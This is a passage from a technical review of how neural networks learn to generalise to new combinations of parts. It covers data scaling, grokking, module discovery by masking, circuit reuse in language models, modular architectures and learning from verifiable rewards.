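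With 50 tokens, 5,000 training examples are enough to cover every test combination if one agreement counts as proof. But one agreement is weak evidence, because two unrelated pairs also agree on a given third token one time in fifty. Chang and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style transformer from scratch on 10,000 examples. It learned combinations with many supporting agreements quickly and those with few much more slowly, even over 50,000 passes through the data. Its accuracy on inputs outside the coverage stayed at the guessing rate. With ordinary training times, full generalisation appeared abruptly at about 20,000 examples, a third of the 61,000 combinations the experiment allowed.

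If a learner needs k agreements before it treats two pairs as interchangeable, the number of examples it needs grows with the number of tokens n like

$$n^{\,2.5-0.5/k},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent is 2 for one agreement and 2.25 for two, and it never reaches 2.5. Chang and colleagues first proved this as a lower bound. In a later version of the paper, *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, they proved that this much data is also enough. The transformer's measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens multiplied the data it needed by almost five. Enlarging the network from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters left the exponent unchanged. The exponent for Mamba, a design that carries a running state along the sequence instead of using attention, fell in the predicted range as well.

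Most of this growth is unavoidable, because a random table for n tokens has n² entries and no learner can work out an entry without evidence about it. Seeing only the joint answer raises the data requirement above n² by a factor that, at the measured rate, grows about 1.8-fold for each tenfold increase in tokens. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a larger network can't make up for missing data than that transformers are wasteful on this task.

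A third lookup raised the exponent to 2.58. When the training data also included the middle tokens, the exponent dropped to 1.76 and was almost the same for two, three and five lookups. The tables still have n² entries, so an exponent below 2 presumably holds only over the sizes Chang and colleagues tested.

Substitution works much less well if the second token feeds into both tables, because two pairs with the same middle token are then interchangeable only if they also share their second token. With 50 tokens, each second token occurs in training with about 35 first tokens. Roughly half of those pairs share their middle token with none of the others, so they have no substitute. Chang and colleagues' transformers failed to generalise fully on this task in normal training, even with 50,000 of the 61,000 combinations. Showing the middle tokens helped but did not solve the problem. After 36,000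 passes, one network reached 96%, but its activations still represented the same middle token differently for each second token.

### Generalisation that arrives late

Very long training can also matter for chains of facts, such as combining "Barack's wife is Michelle" with "Michelle is born in 1964" to complete "Barack's wife is born in". *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), which gives this example, trained transformers on single facts and on some of the chains they form. In the training data, 95% of the facts also appeared in chains, and the other 5% appeared only as single facts.

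The transformers learned to complete new chains of facts from the first group long after they had fitted the training data, a delay known as grokking. They did not learn to chain facts they had seen only on their own. This matches the counting argument for the string family, in which a learner must see sorting at step three before it can sort at step three. Here, a fact must appear in one chain before the network can use it in another.

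The amount of chained data matters too. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) describes a minimum ratio of chained to single facts for each relation, such as "wife of", below which the late improvement never happens. This threshold is approximate and varies with the architecture. According to *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), a transformer uses the same internal route to its answers before and after the delay, and long training gradually brings memorised facts into that route. If so, longer training helps with facts that the data already connects to others, but can't make up for missing chains.

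### When more tasks and larger networks are enough

Redhardt and colleagues reached a more optimistic result when they trained ordinary multilayer perceptrons on their task families. Each task is a small network built from up to K of M modules. The perceptron receives an input and a description of which modules are in use, and must produce the small network's output.

Generalisation to new sets of modules improved with more modules, a higher limit on modules per task, or fewer held-out tasks. A network counted as successful if its predictions explained more than 95% of the variation in the correct outputs on held-out tasks (an R² above 0.95). The number of training tasks needed to reach this level grew more slowly than the number of tasks in the family, and transformers needed fewer training tasks than perceptrons. As in the paper's definition, the number of examples per task was unlimited.

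Larger networks also did better, even though extra capacity gives them more room to memorise. This may be because memorising becomes far more complicated than the general solution as the family grows, since Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network of size proportional to M is enough for the general solution. If gradient descent favours simple solutions, as much other evidence suggests, it will increasingly find the general one. Nobody has proved that it must, and the addition grids show that a network can still partly memorise the answer despite a preference for small weights.

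The form of the task description made little difference. With 16 modules used up to three at a time, the networks reached an R² of at least 0.95 for all six forms tried, including instructions in words, a scrambled code, and a few solved examples. When a network generalised, a linear formula could identify the modules in use from its internal activations. In networks that failed to generalise, the deeper layers had lost this information, even when the input included it directly.

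### Which sets of combinations are enough

At minimum, every part must occur somewhere in the training data. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) call this requirement compositional support in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*. The adversarially chosen training sets for parity could make a transformer fail because they violated this requirement by withholding a skill altogether.

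Redhardt and colleagues add a second condition, connected support, which Schug and colleagues had identified in 2023 for networks that generate the weights of other networks. It requires that the modules not split into groups that never appear together in a training task. Suppose each task combines two of the modules A, B, C and D, and training contains only A with B and C with D. Every module appears, but the condition fails because no training task combines A or B with C or D.

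Suppose each module supplies two numbers, a task adds its modules' numbers position by position, and the answer is the sum of the positive results. Suppose also that no training task joins A or B with C or D. If A is (2, 0) and C is (−1, 3), together they give (1, 3) and the answer is 4. Swapping the two positions in both C and D doesn't change the answer to any task built only from C and D, because the order of the positions doesn't affect the sum. But C is now (3, −1), so A with C gives (5, −1) and the answer is 5. The training data fits both versions equally well, so no learner can tell from it which is right. Adding one task that joins B with C can distinguish them. If B is (0, 1), the answer to that task is 4 in the first version and 3 in the second.

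Both conditions can be met with few tasks. With 16 modules and two modules per task, eight tasks are enough to show every module once, and fifteen are enough to link them all. Redhardt and colleagues' networks did worse when either condition failed, but meeting both was not sufficient because the networks also needed enough tasks. Making a few modules very common did no harm, while making a few very rare lowered performance noticeably. A network can memorise the few tasks that contain a rare module without learning what the module does in other tasks.

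Pruthi and colleagues measured this kind of imbalance on a continuous scale. They made certain functions more common at certain positions in the training sequences and less common at those positions in the test. Accuracy fell steadily as the training and test distributions diverged, both for transformers trained on final answers and for those trained on every step. Training on intermediate steps therefore doesn't remove the need for the training data to cover the relevant combinations.

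How much the training data must cover also depends on how the parts combine. Wiedemer and colleagues trained networks to draw pictures of two simple shapes from a description of each. In training, one shape always had its standard form while the other varied, so every shape appeared but most pairs did not. An ordinary network reproduced the training pictures almost perfectly but failed on new pairs.

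A model will provably draw every new pair of shapes correctly if it fits the training pictures exactly, has the final step of overlaying one shape on the other built in, and is trained on pictures that together show all of each shape. If the front shape always covers the same piece of the back shape, no picture shows what the hidden piece looks like, so the training set must include pictures with the front shape in other places. This is a strong guarantee from little data, but it holds only for a model whose designer already knows how the parts combine.

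### Combinations in images

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) separated the number of pictures from the number of combinations. They chose two properties, such as colour and shape, with the same number of possible values, and trained networks on a fixed number of combinations per value. The networks had to name both properties in pictures of unseen combinations.

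Performance improved when the training set contained more values (such as "red" or "circle") and more combinations per value, but not when it contained more pictures of the same combinations. With little variety, the networks relied on accidental features of the training set. With a moderate amount, they could tell the values apart. They internally represented a red circle as the sum of a part for "red" and a part for "circle" only when variety was high.

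Additive structure lets the representation of a new combination be calculated from those of familiar ones. For example, red circle minus red square plus blue square gives blue circle. The same arithmetic gives 2 for the missing cell of the addition grid. Uselis and colleagues proved that once a network has this structure, two training combinations per value are enough for perfect generalisation, which for 100 colours and 100 shapes means 200 of the 10,000 combinations. But in their experiments, networks trained from scratch acquired the structure only after seeing a wide range of combinations, so the theorem doesn't show that 200 are enough to train one.

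Large pretrained vision models, including CLIP and DINO, did better than chance on unseen combinations but were far from perfect. Uselis and colleagues designed the evaluation to favour the models, even choosing the version of each that scored best on the test itself, so the failures are stronger evidence than the successes. They also found that many plausible combinations, such as "melted apple", appear rarely or never in LAION-400M, a collection of hundreds of millions of captioned images, so even a very large dataset can lack most of the possible combinations.

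### Why the results seem to conflict

Some of these experiments suggest that scale solves the problem and others that it doesn't, but they scaled different things.

| Experiment | What the researchers increased | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, two lookups | Number of tokens, then network size | 99% correct on new combinations soon after fitting the training data | Data needed grows like n^2.26, whatever the network size |
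| Redhardt and colleagues, summed modules | Number of tasks, then network size | R² above 0.95 on new sets of modules | Both help |
| Uselis and colleagues, two properties of an image | Pictures per combination, then combinations | Accuracy on new combinations | Only more combinations help |

The two growth rates are compatible. In the two-lookup task, the number of possible inputs grows like n³, so at the measured rate the share a network must see falls by a factor of about 5.5 for each tenfold increase in tokens. Redhardt and colleagues also found that the share of tasks needed falls as the family grows. The two-lookup result sounds discouraging and theirs encouraging mainly because the first measures the data needed against the number of tokens and the second against the number of combinations.

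The remaining difference comes from the tasks. In Redhardt and colleagues' task, the modules act together, their outputs vary smoothly, and the network receives a description of the modules in use. Chang and colleagues' network has to discover a hidden middle token from tables with no pattern in them. A larger network helps when the difficulty is fitting a complicated but regular function, but it can't supply the agreements between pairs that Chang and colleagues' task requires.

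Results also depend on what counts as a new combination, as Pruthi and colleagues showed with transformers trained on final answers. In one experiment, they used six secret codes, each replacing every letter with another, and tested the transformers on unseen sequences of codes. No two sequences had the same overall effect, and the transformers scored 0%, even on sequences of two codes. Transformers trained on every step scored nearly 100%. Six codes may have been too few, since Redhardt and colleagues' networks improved as the number of modules grew.

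On the string functions, the transformers trained on final answers scored much higher, in some settings close to 100%, because many "unseen" sequences had the same overall effect as one from the training set. Pruthi and colleagues removed these duplicates from the test by comparing the sequences' outputs on random strings. Accuracy was 84% when they excluded only sequences that matched a training sequence on at least 95% of the strings, and 4% when a match on 1% was enough to exclude a sequence.

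Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model with 8 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern when trained to predict the output of short programs. Training on some implementations of a function clearly improved its predictions for other implementations of that function, but its predictions improved only slightly for functions with no implementation in the training set.

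## Whether networks reuse parts internally

A network that answers new combinations correctly may still hold several copies of the same skill, each trained on a different part of the data. Copies raise sample complexity because an example that improves one doesn't improve the others. Test scores can't reveal these copies, so researchers look for them in the weights and activations of trained networks.

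### Finding the weights behind a skill

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, developed a method that finds which weights a network needs for one function. It has four steps:

1. Train the network on the whole task until it is nearly perfect, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose one function, such as addition, and collect examples of that function alone.
3. Give every weight an on/off switch that starts with a 90% chance of being on. Train the switches on those examples, with a small penalty that pushes each one towards off. A switch stays on only if the network's answers would suffer without that weight.
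4. Fix each switch at on or off. The resulting pattern is a mask, and the weights it keeps are the module for that function.

A switch can only keep or remove a weight. If it could also rescale the weight, the masking step might add an ability the network didn't already have.

One way to measure the overlap between the masks for two functions is to divide the number of weights they share by the number in at least one mask. Another is to divide it by the number in the smaller mask. If addition uses 100 weights, multiplication uses 400, and they share 80, the first measure gives 80/420 = 0.19 and the second gives 80/100 = 0.8. The first result is low because the masks differ in size, even though most of the addition mask lies inside the multiplication mask.

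Csordás and colleagues looked for specialisation, meaning that different functions use different weights, and reuse, meaning that the same function uses the same weights wherever it occurs. Nobody knows how much overlap a good solution should have, so they relied mainly on the effects of removing a module.

### One addition learned twice

In one test of specialisation, networks learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result, with an extra input specifying the operation. Masks identified the weights used for each operation. The two masks overlapped most in the first and last layers, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. A multilayer perceptron cut down to its addition weights tended to add even when the input specified multiplication, so the networks had separated the two operations to some degree.

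In the test for reuse, a perceptron had to add two pairs of numbers, outputting a + b and c + d. Each pair had its own input and output units, but both used the same range of numbers. The researchers presented one pair at a time, so a single adder in the middle layers could have computed both sums.

| Weights kept in the perceptron | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
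| Only the module for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except the module for a + b | 20% | 94% |

The last row is the informative one. A shared adder would have been part of the a + b module, so removing that module would have ruined both sums. Instead, c + d barely suffered, which means that the network had a second adder. A recurrent network gave an even cleaner result, with 2% on a + b and 100% on c + d. (The 1% in the middle row says little, because that mask had no reason to keep the input connections for c and d.)

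Sharing parts would also have been useful to the network, since the operation and the numbers were identical. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on whether two functions use the same inputs and outputs than on whether they are the same function.

In one experiment, a multilayer perceptron learned a series of image tasks, each of which scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits in a different way. Relearning the first layer is enough to unscramble the pixels, so every later layer could have served all the tasks. But the network reused few weights from earlier tasks until it ran out of free ones.

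Csordás and colleagues suggest that the network learned two adders because reuse requires routing. To use one adder for both sums, the network must bring c and d to it in the same form as a and b, then send the result to the right place. In a standard network, the weights that move information also change it, and training rarely finds weights that move it unchanged. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly. They also don't measure how many extra examples the network needed to learn the second adder. If each adder is trained only on its own pair of numbers, a network with ten such pairs would have to learn addition ten times.

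### Masks on SCAN

The same method can be used on a network that already solves every combination. Csordás and colleagues trained a recurrent network and a transformer on a random split of SCAN's commands, so that both learned the full task. They then trained a mask on a restricted training set, such as the one where "jump" appears only on its own, and tested the masked network on the commands missing from that set.

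The mask trained on the restricted set removed almost half of the recurrent network's output weights for the jump action, and accuracy on the commands missing from that set dropped sharply. If one set of weights carried out "twice" for every verb, the mask would have kept those weights, because the restricted set also needs them. Csordás and colleagues infer that the network had learned to recognise patterns of words that call for a jump, instead of a general rule for repeating an action. In networks trained on mathematics problems, masks trained on easy problems similarly removed weights that harder problems of the same kind needed.

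This evidence is weaker than the evidence from double addition. When "jump" appears only on its own, the mask can drop whatever connects "jump" to the other verbs. The composed commands would then fail even if the weights for "twice" were shared and intact, so the test can't distinguish a missing rule from a missing connection to it.

### Separate parts for separate skills

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, used masks to look for the skills that make up a composite task. In one task, each example has four images of two shapes. In three of the images, one shape is inside the other and touches it, and the network must pick out the image that breaks this rule. The two skills are detecting whether one shape is inside the other and detecting whether the shapes touch.

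The researchers trained a mask to find the module for "inside", then tested the module on examples decided by whether one shape is inside another and on examples decided by whether the shapes touch. If the network had learned the skills separately, the module would do better on the "inside" examples, and removing it would hurt performance on those examples more than on the others. If the network had stored only the whole rule, it would have no such module, and any part of it would do equally well on both kinds of example.

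Two convolutional networks and a small version of BERT mostly followed the second pattern, with some mixed results. One network, for example, handled "contact" in a small separate module but spread the counting of shapes more widely. Pretraining made the modules more distinct in language but not in vision.

Masking can sometimes reveal a working subnetwork even in an untrained network, so Lepori and colleagues repeated the procedure on networks with random weights as a control. Three of their patterns did not differ significantly from the control, but the rest did, which is good evidence that training creates separable skills without explicit instruction.

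These results are consistent with the two adders, because both studies find specialisation. Lepori and colleagues did not test whether one module serves the same skill in two places, but they point out that Csordás and colleagues never searched SCAN for a module that carries out "repeat". Their own method can find only skills that researchers think to look for, and they leave open how separable skills relate to success on new combinations.

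### Circuits shared between tasks

Better evidence of reuse comes from language models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT2-Medium. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert are together and that Robert gives a ring to someone, and it must complete the sentence with "Matthew". In the other, the prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one.

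The researchers traced each answer to the attention heads behind it, which are the transformer components that carry information from some positions in the text to others. They ran the model on two prompts with different answers, replaced one head's output on the first prompt with its output on the second, and measured how much the answer changed. They found the heads that affect the answer directly, then worked backwards to the heads that affect those. This gave them a circuit, a small set of connected components that accounts for most of the behaviour.

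The circuits for the name task and the colour task both detected a repeated word and used it to decide which of several candidates to copy. Of the 32 most important attention heads across the two tasks, 25 (78%) belonged to both circuits. The circuits differed in how they chose the candidate. In the name task, some heads suppressed the repeated name, leaving the other name to be copied. In the colour task, heads picked out the object in the question.

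GPT2-Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. It always named one of the three colours, but often the wrong one. The suppressing heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. Forcing four heads to attend to the two wrong colours raised accuracy to 93.7%. That increase is less impressive than it looks, because the intervention identified the wrong colours for the model. The more useful finding is that the copying heads then paid less attention to the suppressed candidates, as they do in the name task.

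Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap. Merullo and colleagues compared the name circuit with another group's circuit for a "greater than" task, in which the model completes a span of years with a later year, and found essentially no overlap. They also acknowledge having no exact way to measure overlap, and the 78% depends on counting only the top 2% of heads. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), which reviews later work of this kind, concludes that reuse occurs but that nobody should assume its presence or absence in a new setting.

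Anthropic reported in 2025 that the features its language model uses for addition (patterns of internal activity that each respond to one recognisable thing) were also active in contexts unrelated to written sums. Like the double-addition test, this finding concerns one skill used in several places, but unlike that test, it suggests that the network reuses the skill. Differences in training may explain the contrast. A language model is trained on addition in a huge variety of texts, all of which use the same input and output units, whereas the two sums in the earlier test had separate ones. Neither finding shows how many training examples sharing saved.

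### Symbolic structure in the activations

A network can also reuse parts in its internal representations. If it encodes "spy" the same way whether the word is the subject or the object of a sentence, whatever it learns about the word in one position is available in the other.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks reuse parts internally. They used a scheme that Smolensky, a co-author, proposed in 1990, which multiplies each part by its role and adds up the results. Their method, DISCOVER, takes a trained network, such as one that reverses lists of letters, and fits a vector for each letter and each role, plus one linear transformation, so that Smolensky's formula comes as close as possible to the network's internal pattern for each list. They then replace the network's pattern with the formula's and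 check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

They did this for four network designs and three tasks (copying, reversing and interleaving lists). When the formula defined each letter's role by its position from both ends of the list, it gave the right answer at least 97.3% of the time on average in all twelve cases. This result is informative because the method can fail. A formula that recorded only which letters were present, without their positions, did badly on all three tasks and worked well only for networks trained to sort, where the original order doesn't matter.

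McCoy and colleagues then tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. At every layer, they replaced the model's representations of the varying input with those produced by the formula. The model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal level on every task.

The formula also predicts how to edit a representation. In the toy example, the pattern for John loving the girl was (3, −1, 1, 3). Mary's vector is (0, 1), which becomes (0, 0, 1, −1) in the beloved role. Subtracting the girl as beloved, (2, −2, −1, 1), and adding Mary as beloved gives (1, 1, 3, 1), the pattern for John loving Mary. In GPT-OSS, a similar edit to the representation of −2 + 3 × −4 replaced the 3 with an 8, and the model's answer changed from −14 to −34. Across 31 kinds of edit, including moving an adjective from a sentence's object to its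 subject, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average.

The most direct test of reuse checked whether the network stores "C in third place" as a separate item, unrelated to C in other places. The researchers withheld some pairings of part and role when fitting the formula, then used it to predict the network's patterns for those pairings. For almost every network, the formula predicted them well above a demanding baseline, which would be impossible if the pairings were unrelated items.

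That is strong evidence that trained networks represent familiar structures in a systematic way, but it has three limits. First, the researchers have to propose the roles, and a successful formula may contain distinctions that the network doesn't make. Second, the method describes the network's activation patterns, not the weights that produce them, so it can't show whether the network uses one set of weights or several. Third, the pairings were withheld only when fitting the formula, and the network itself had trained on them.

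McCoy and colleagues think the third point may explain how networks can have compositional representations and still fail on new combinations, as in the COGS test with "hedgehog". They compare this to a table that stores a separate list of numbers for each word. Training might set the numbers so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". But if "queen" never appeared in training, nothing would make its numbers fit this pattern.

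The structure is also approximate. Another network correctly reconstructed complicated sentences from GPT-OSS's representation of the final full stop 71% of the time, and 96% of the time when given the formula's version instead. The formula seems to have removed noise from a pattern that the model implements imperfectly.

### Fractured representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Kumar and colleagues, argues that ordinary training tends to produce fractured and entangled representations. Fractured means that the network stores one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled means that things that should be independent interfere with each other. The main evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. Networks from Picbreeder, a project in which people bred pictures by repeatedly selecting the ones they liked, had tidy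 internal parts. Networks trained by gradient descent reproduced the same pictures with much messier parts.

This result shows that a network can produce correct output without having an orderly internal structure. It is weaker evidence about large models, which handle many inputs and so would benefit more from sharing parts than a network that draws a single picture.

Whether a network looks entangled also depends on whether one examines individual units or directions in its activity. Individual units in transformers usually respond to mixtures of things, but *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) points out that this is compatible with clean modules, since each module may occupy its own set of directions instead of its own set of units. The DISCOVER results support this, because each edit changes every number in a representation and still has a precise effect.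 The two adders would still be independent if one examined directions, because Csordás and colleagues found them by removing weights and observing the answers.

### Building the modules in

If training doesn't produce reusable modules by itself, a designer can divide the network into modules in advance. But the modules still have to learn different functions. Boopathy and colleagues' modular networks needed more data than ordinary ones until a special rule set the direction each module responded to.

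*Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022), by Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, tested this on artificial tasks governed by separate rules. Ideally, each module would handle one rule. When the researchers assigned each rule to a module themselves, the system specialised perfectly and performed best, with the clearest advantage when there were many rules. When the system had to learn the assignment in training, some modules went largely unused and others mixed several rules. Both problems worsened as the number of rules grew. Telling the system which part of the input identifies the rule reduced the underuse of modules but did not eliminate it.

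Modules help, but ordinary training doesn't reliably find the right way to divide a task among them, and it does worst in the cases where a good division would help most.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023) worked out why in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, using a setting simple enough to solve exactly. In one example, eight objects differ in size, shape and colour. The input gives these three features and the object's position in a row, which is encoded as one of eight separate signals. The network must output three left or right turns, which depend on the features, and a memorised behaviour unique to each object.

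The turns have a structure that a learner can use. Suppose each turn copies one feature, with large, square and red written as +1 and their opposites as −1. The large red square is then (1, 1, 1), which is the sum of (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1). A linear learner that uses only the features can therefore get the turns for the large red square by adding its answers for the other three objects. Three objects chosen at random determine the turns for all eight 57% of the time, and four do so 91% of the time. The memorised behaviours have no such structure, so the learner has to see all eight objects.

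However, the network can still use the position signals when it learns the turns. Suppose a network with a single layer of weights, all starting at zero, trains on those three objects using all the inputs. Gradient descent splits the weight between features and positions, so the network outputs 0.5 instead of 1 for the large red square. Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same memorisation leak in addition grids.

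Jarvis and colleagues proved that networks without modules never learn a purely feature-based rule for any dataset in the family they studied, even though such a rule exists. Modular networks do learn it, but only if the division between modules exactly separates the structured part of the task from the rest. A module that receives the features and produces only the turns learns the rule, but one that also receives the positions does not. The proofs cover linear networks, and the results agreed with an experiment in which convolutional networks labelled handwritten numbers from 0 to 999. The designer must therefore already know much of the structure that the modules are supposed to learn.

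Other researchers change the training to encourage specialisation. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, added a penalty that favours using few connections. Small subnetworks for particular tasks emerged, mostly in the deeper layers, while the earlier layers stayed shared. The researchers could reconnect these subnetworks without retraining to rebuild a composite computation, but the network had already learned that computation. The result therefore shows that the parts can be recombined, but not that they can handle anything new. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), modules compete to process each image and come to specialise in groups of similar classes, with no loss of accuracy. That study modularised only part of the network and measured specialisation, not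 data efficiency.

### Separating what to do from how to do it

In *Separating the what and how of compositional computation*, Shan, Sun and Duncker (2025) did not use gradient descent to determine the division of labour within the network. They used six tasks from neuroscience experiments. In one, the learner sees a direction, remembers it and then responds towards it. In another, it responds in the opposite direction. Each task is a sequence of stages, such as waiting, seeing the stimulus, remembering and responding, and many stages occur in several tasks.

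One system infers which stage a trial is in. It builds a statistical model of the inputs and correct responses at each stage and of the order in which stages tend to occur, and it adds a new stage when a trial doesn't match any existing one. A separate recurrent network learns how to carry out each stage. Its weights are a sum of small components, one per stage, and the first system scales each component according to that stage's estimated probability. When a stage recurs in a new task and the first system recognises it, the network is guaranteed to reuse the same component.

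The system learned the tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. It also found some reuse that the designers hadn't labelled, such as a single stage for both waiting and remembering, which look identical from outside.

Shan and colleagues report that the system needed only a few examples to learn new tasks made of familiar stages, as one would expect from reuse. That count excludes the training on earlier tasks, however, and the system also receives a label for the task it is doing. The statistical model assumes that tasks consist of discrete stages, which is true of these six tasks because they were designed that way.

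### Limiting what each module can read

A module that receives the whole problem does not have to specialise, because it can memorise complete problems. In two 2026 studies, Marincat tested whether hiding most of the problem from modules would lead them to specialise.

The task was to apply up to three operations in a row to a number from 0 to 16. Each of the twelve operations, described in English, multiplied by one constant and added another, modulo 17. For example, starting from 2, "times 5 plus 6" gives 16, the same operation again gives 1, and "times 3 plus 12" then gives 15. Four modules ran in sequence, all of them the same small language model with the same weights. The first read the starting number, and each of the others read one operation and passed on a message consisting of two long lists of numbers. Although the modules shared weights, those weights could still learn to respond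 to whole sequences of operations instead of single ones.

In the restricted version, each module could read only its own part of the problem and the incoming message, while in the open version every module could read everything. Both versions had the same starting weights, sequence of training examples and number of training steps, and training used only final answers.

The earlier study, *What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (Marincat, 2026), trained ten matched pairs of systems, one restricted and one open. The restricted system beat its open twin by at least 20 percentage points in nine pairs, and the median advantage was 76 points on unseen sequences of two operations and 61 points on sequences of three. The study still failed its preregistered test, because the restricted systems' median accuracy on three operations was 69.88% and the threshold was 70%. One open system also learned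 to generalise, reaching 84% on three operations, so the restriction isn't necessary for generalisation.

The follow-up, *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (Marincat, 2026), used a new set of operations and sixty systems, twelve in each of five conditions. Training included every operation on its own, 91 of the 144 possible sequences of two, and 401 of the 1,728 possible sequences of three. No test sequence had the same overall effect as a training sequence, which avoids the false successes that Pruthi and colleagues found in other tests.

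| What each module could read | Median accuracy, two operations | Median accuracy, three operations | Systems above 70% on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own part | 100% | 100% | 12 of 12 |
| Only its own part, with labels | 100% | 100% | 12 of 12 |
| Everything | 12% | 8% | 0 of 12 |
| Everything, with labels | 15% | 14% | 0 of 12 |
| Its own part, and filler text in place of the rest | 94% | 95% | 7 of 12 |

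Guessing would score 6%. Most of the open systems fitted their training sequences but failed on new ones. This time the restricted systems passed the preregistered test, and they did better by a wide margin in all twelve labelled pairs.

Marincat also tested the messages the modules sent each other. Replacing a message with one from another problem that had reached the same intermediate number left the answer unchanged. Replacing it with a message for a number 3 higher changed the answer to exactly what the remaining operations would give from that number. Both results held every time in all eighteen restricted systems examined, on problems the systems had solved before the replacement. The modules had thus learned to pass on the running result in a form that didn't depend on how they had reached it, which lets one skill follow any other.

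The cause of the effect is less certain than the effect itself. Hiding the other parts removes the chance to memorise whole sequences, but it also identifies each module's operation. The labels marking each part as "mine" or "other" were meant to separate these two effects, but the open systems never learned to use them. The filler text was also meant to separate them, but its results were mixed and inconclusive. Results also became visible before all the systems had finished training, which broke the study's plan, though Marincat reports making no design changes in response.

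The study trained each system on 640,000 examples, which was enough for the restricted systems but far from enough for the open ones. It doesn't show how little data the restricted systems needed, or whether the open ones would eventually have matched them. As in the other successful modular designs, a person had already divided the problem into the right pieces and assigned each piece to a module.

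## Intermediate steps, rewards and outer programs

Each of Marincat's restricted modules took the result so far and one operation as input, and the systems built from them solved almost every new sequence of operations. A single language model can get much of the same effect by writing out its intermediate steps. For example, when asked to reverse "planet", remove the vowels, shift the letters, sort them and double them, it writes "tenalp" and then "tnlp". The third step then only requires shifting four letters that are already in its text. Its training data may never have included this sequence of five operations, but it included many examples of shifting short strings.

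Writing out intermediate steps also makes it easier to reuse weights. A transformer that answers in one pass must do the first operation in its early layers and the last in its late ones. If sorting comes first in one task and last in another, it needs two copies of sorting. A model that writes out its steps runs all its layers again for every token, so it can use the same copy at any step. It could still memorise whole sequences instead, because the full instruction stays visible.

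The model also has to choose the next step. In the string task, the instruction lists the operations, so the model only has to keep its place, but a maths problem doesn't list the methods that solve it. Worked solutions can teach the choice, and labelled steps make some otherwise infeasible tasks learnable, but somebody has to write them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only a checker for the final answer, though it is less obvious that such a reward can teach a model what to do at each step.

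### How a reward reaches the steps

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analysed a simplified language model with a fixed stock of skills. At each step the model picks a skill at random, with probabilities that depend only on the step number, and the skill writes the next token. Training changes these probabilities but not the skills. In each iteration, the model makes a batch of attempts, a checker accepts or rejects each result, and training moves the probabilities towards the choices in the accepted attempts.

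The effect on any one choice depends on the task-advantage ratio, which compares the chance of success with and without that choice:

$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{accepted}\mid\text{the model chooses this skill at this step})}{P(\text{accepted}\mid\text{the model chooses another skill at this step})}.$$

Let p be the model's current probability of choosing the skill at that step, and q the skill's share of the choices at that step among accepted attempts. Training strengthens the skill in proportion to q − p, and Bayes' rule gives

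$$q-p=q\,(1-p)\left(1-\frac{1}{\rho}\right).$$

The skill therefore gains probability when the ratio is above 1 and loses it when the ratio is below 1.

In a two-step example from Barzilai and colleagues, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal chance. At each step, the model uses one of two skills, "write 1" or "write 2". The checker accepts "1, 1" after either prompt, but "2, 2" only after the prompt 1. Always writing 1 is therefore the correct composition, while always writing 2 works half the time.

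Suppose the model writes 1 with probability p at each step. If it writes 1 at one step, it succeeds with probability p, because it must also write 1 at the other. If it writes 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2, because it must write 2 again and the prompt must have been 1. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 2p/(1 − p), so writing 1 is more likely to succeed when p is above one third. The table shows this calculation for two starting models.

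| | p = 0.4 | p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance after writing 1 | 40% | 25% |
| Chance of acceptance after writing 2 | 30% | 37.5% |
| Task-advantage ratio for writing 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Share of 1s in accepted attempts | 47% | 18% |
| Acceptance rate before training | 34% | 34.4% |
| Acceptance rate after long training | 100% | 50% |

1s are over-represented among the first model's successes, so training makes it write them more often until it is always right. The second model instead settles on "2, 2". After that, none of its accepted attempts contain a 1, so training can't move it back. Before training, the two models score almost the same, with the second slightly ahead. The acceptance rate is p² + (1 − p)²/2, which is lowest at p = 1/3, and training raises it by moving p further from 1/3 on whichever side it starts.

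In a longer chain, training succeeds if the correct skill has an advantage at every step. Suppose its ratio is always at least 1 + α, every wrong skill's ratio is below 1, and both conditions continue to hold as the model improves. Barzilai and colleagues proved that for a chain of S steps, training then reaches an acceptance rate of at least 1 − ε, with high probability, within about

$$C\left(1+\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)\frac{S^2\ln(S/m)}{m^2}$$

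iterations. Here C is a constant, and m is the smaller of ε and the starting model's lowest probability of making the right choice at any step. Apart from the logarithm, doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound by four. A right choice that the starting model makes 1% of the time can need about 100 times as many iterations as one it makes 10% of the time.

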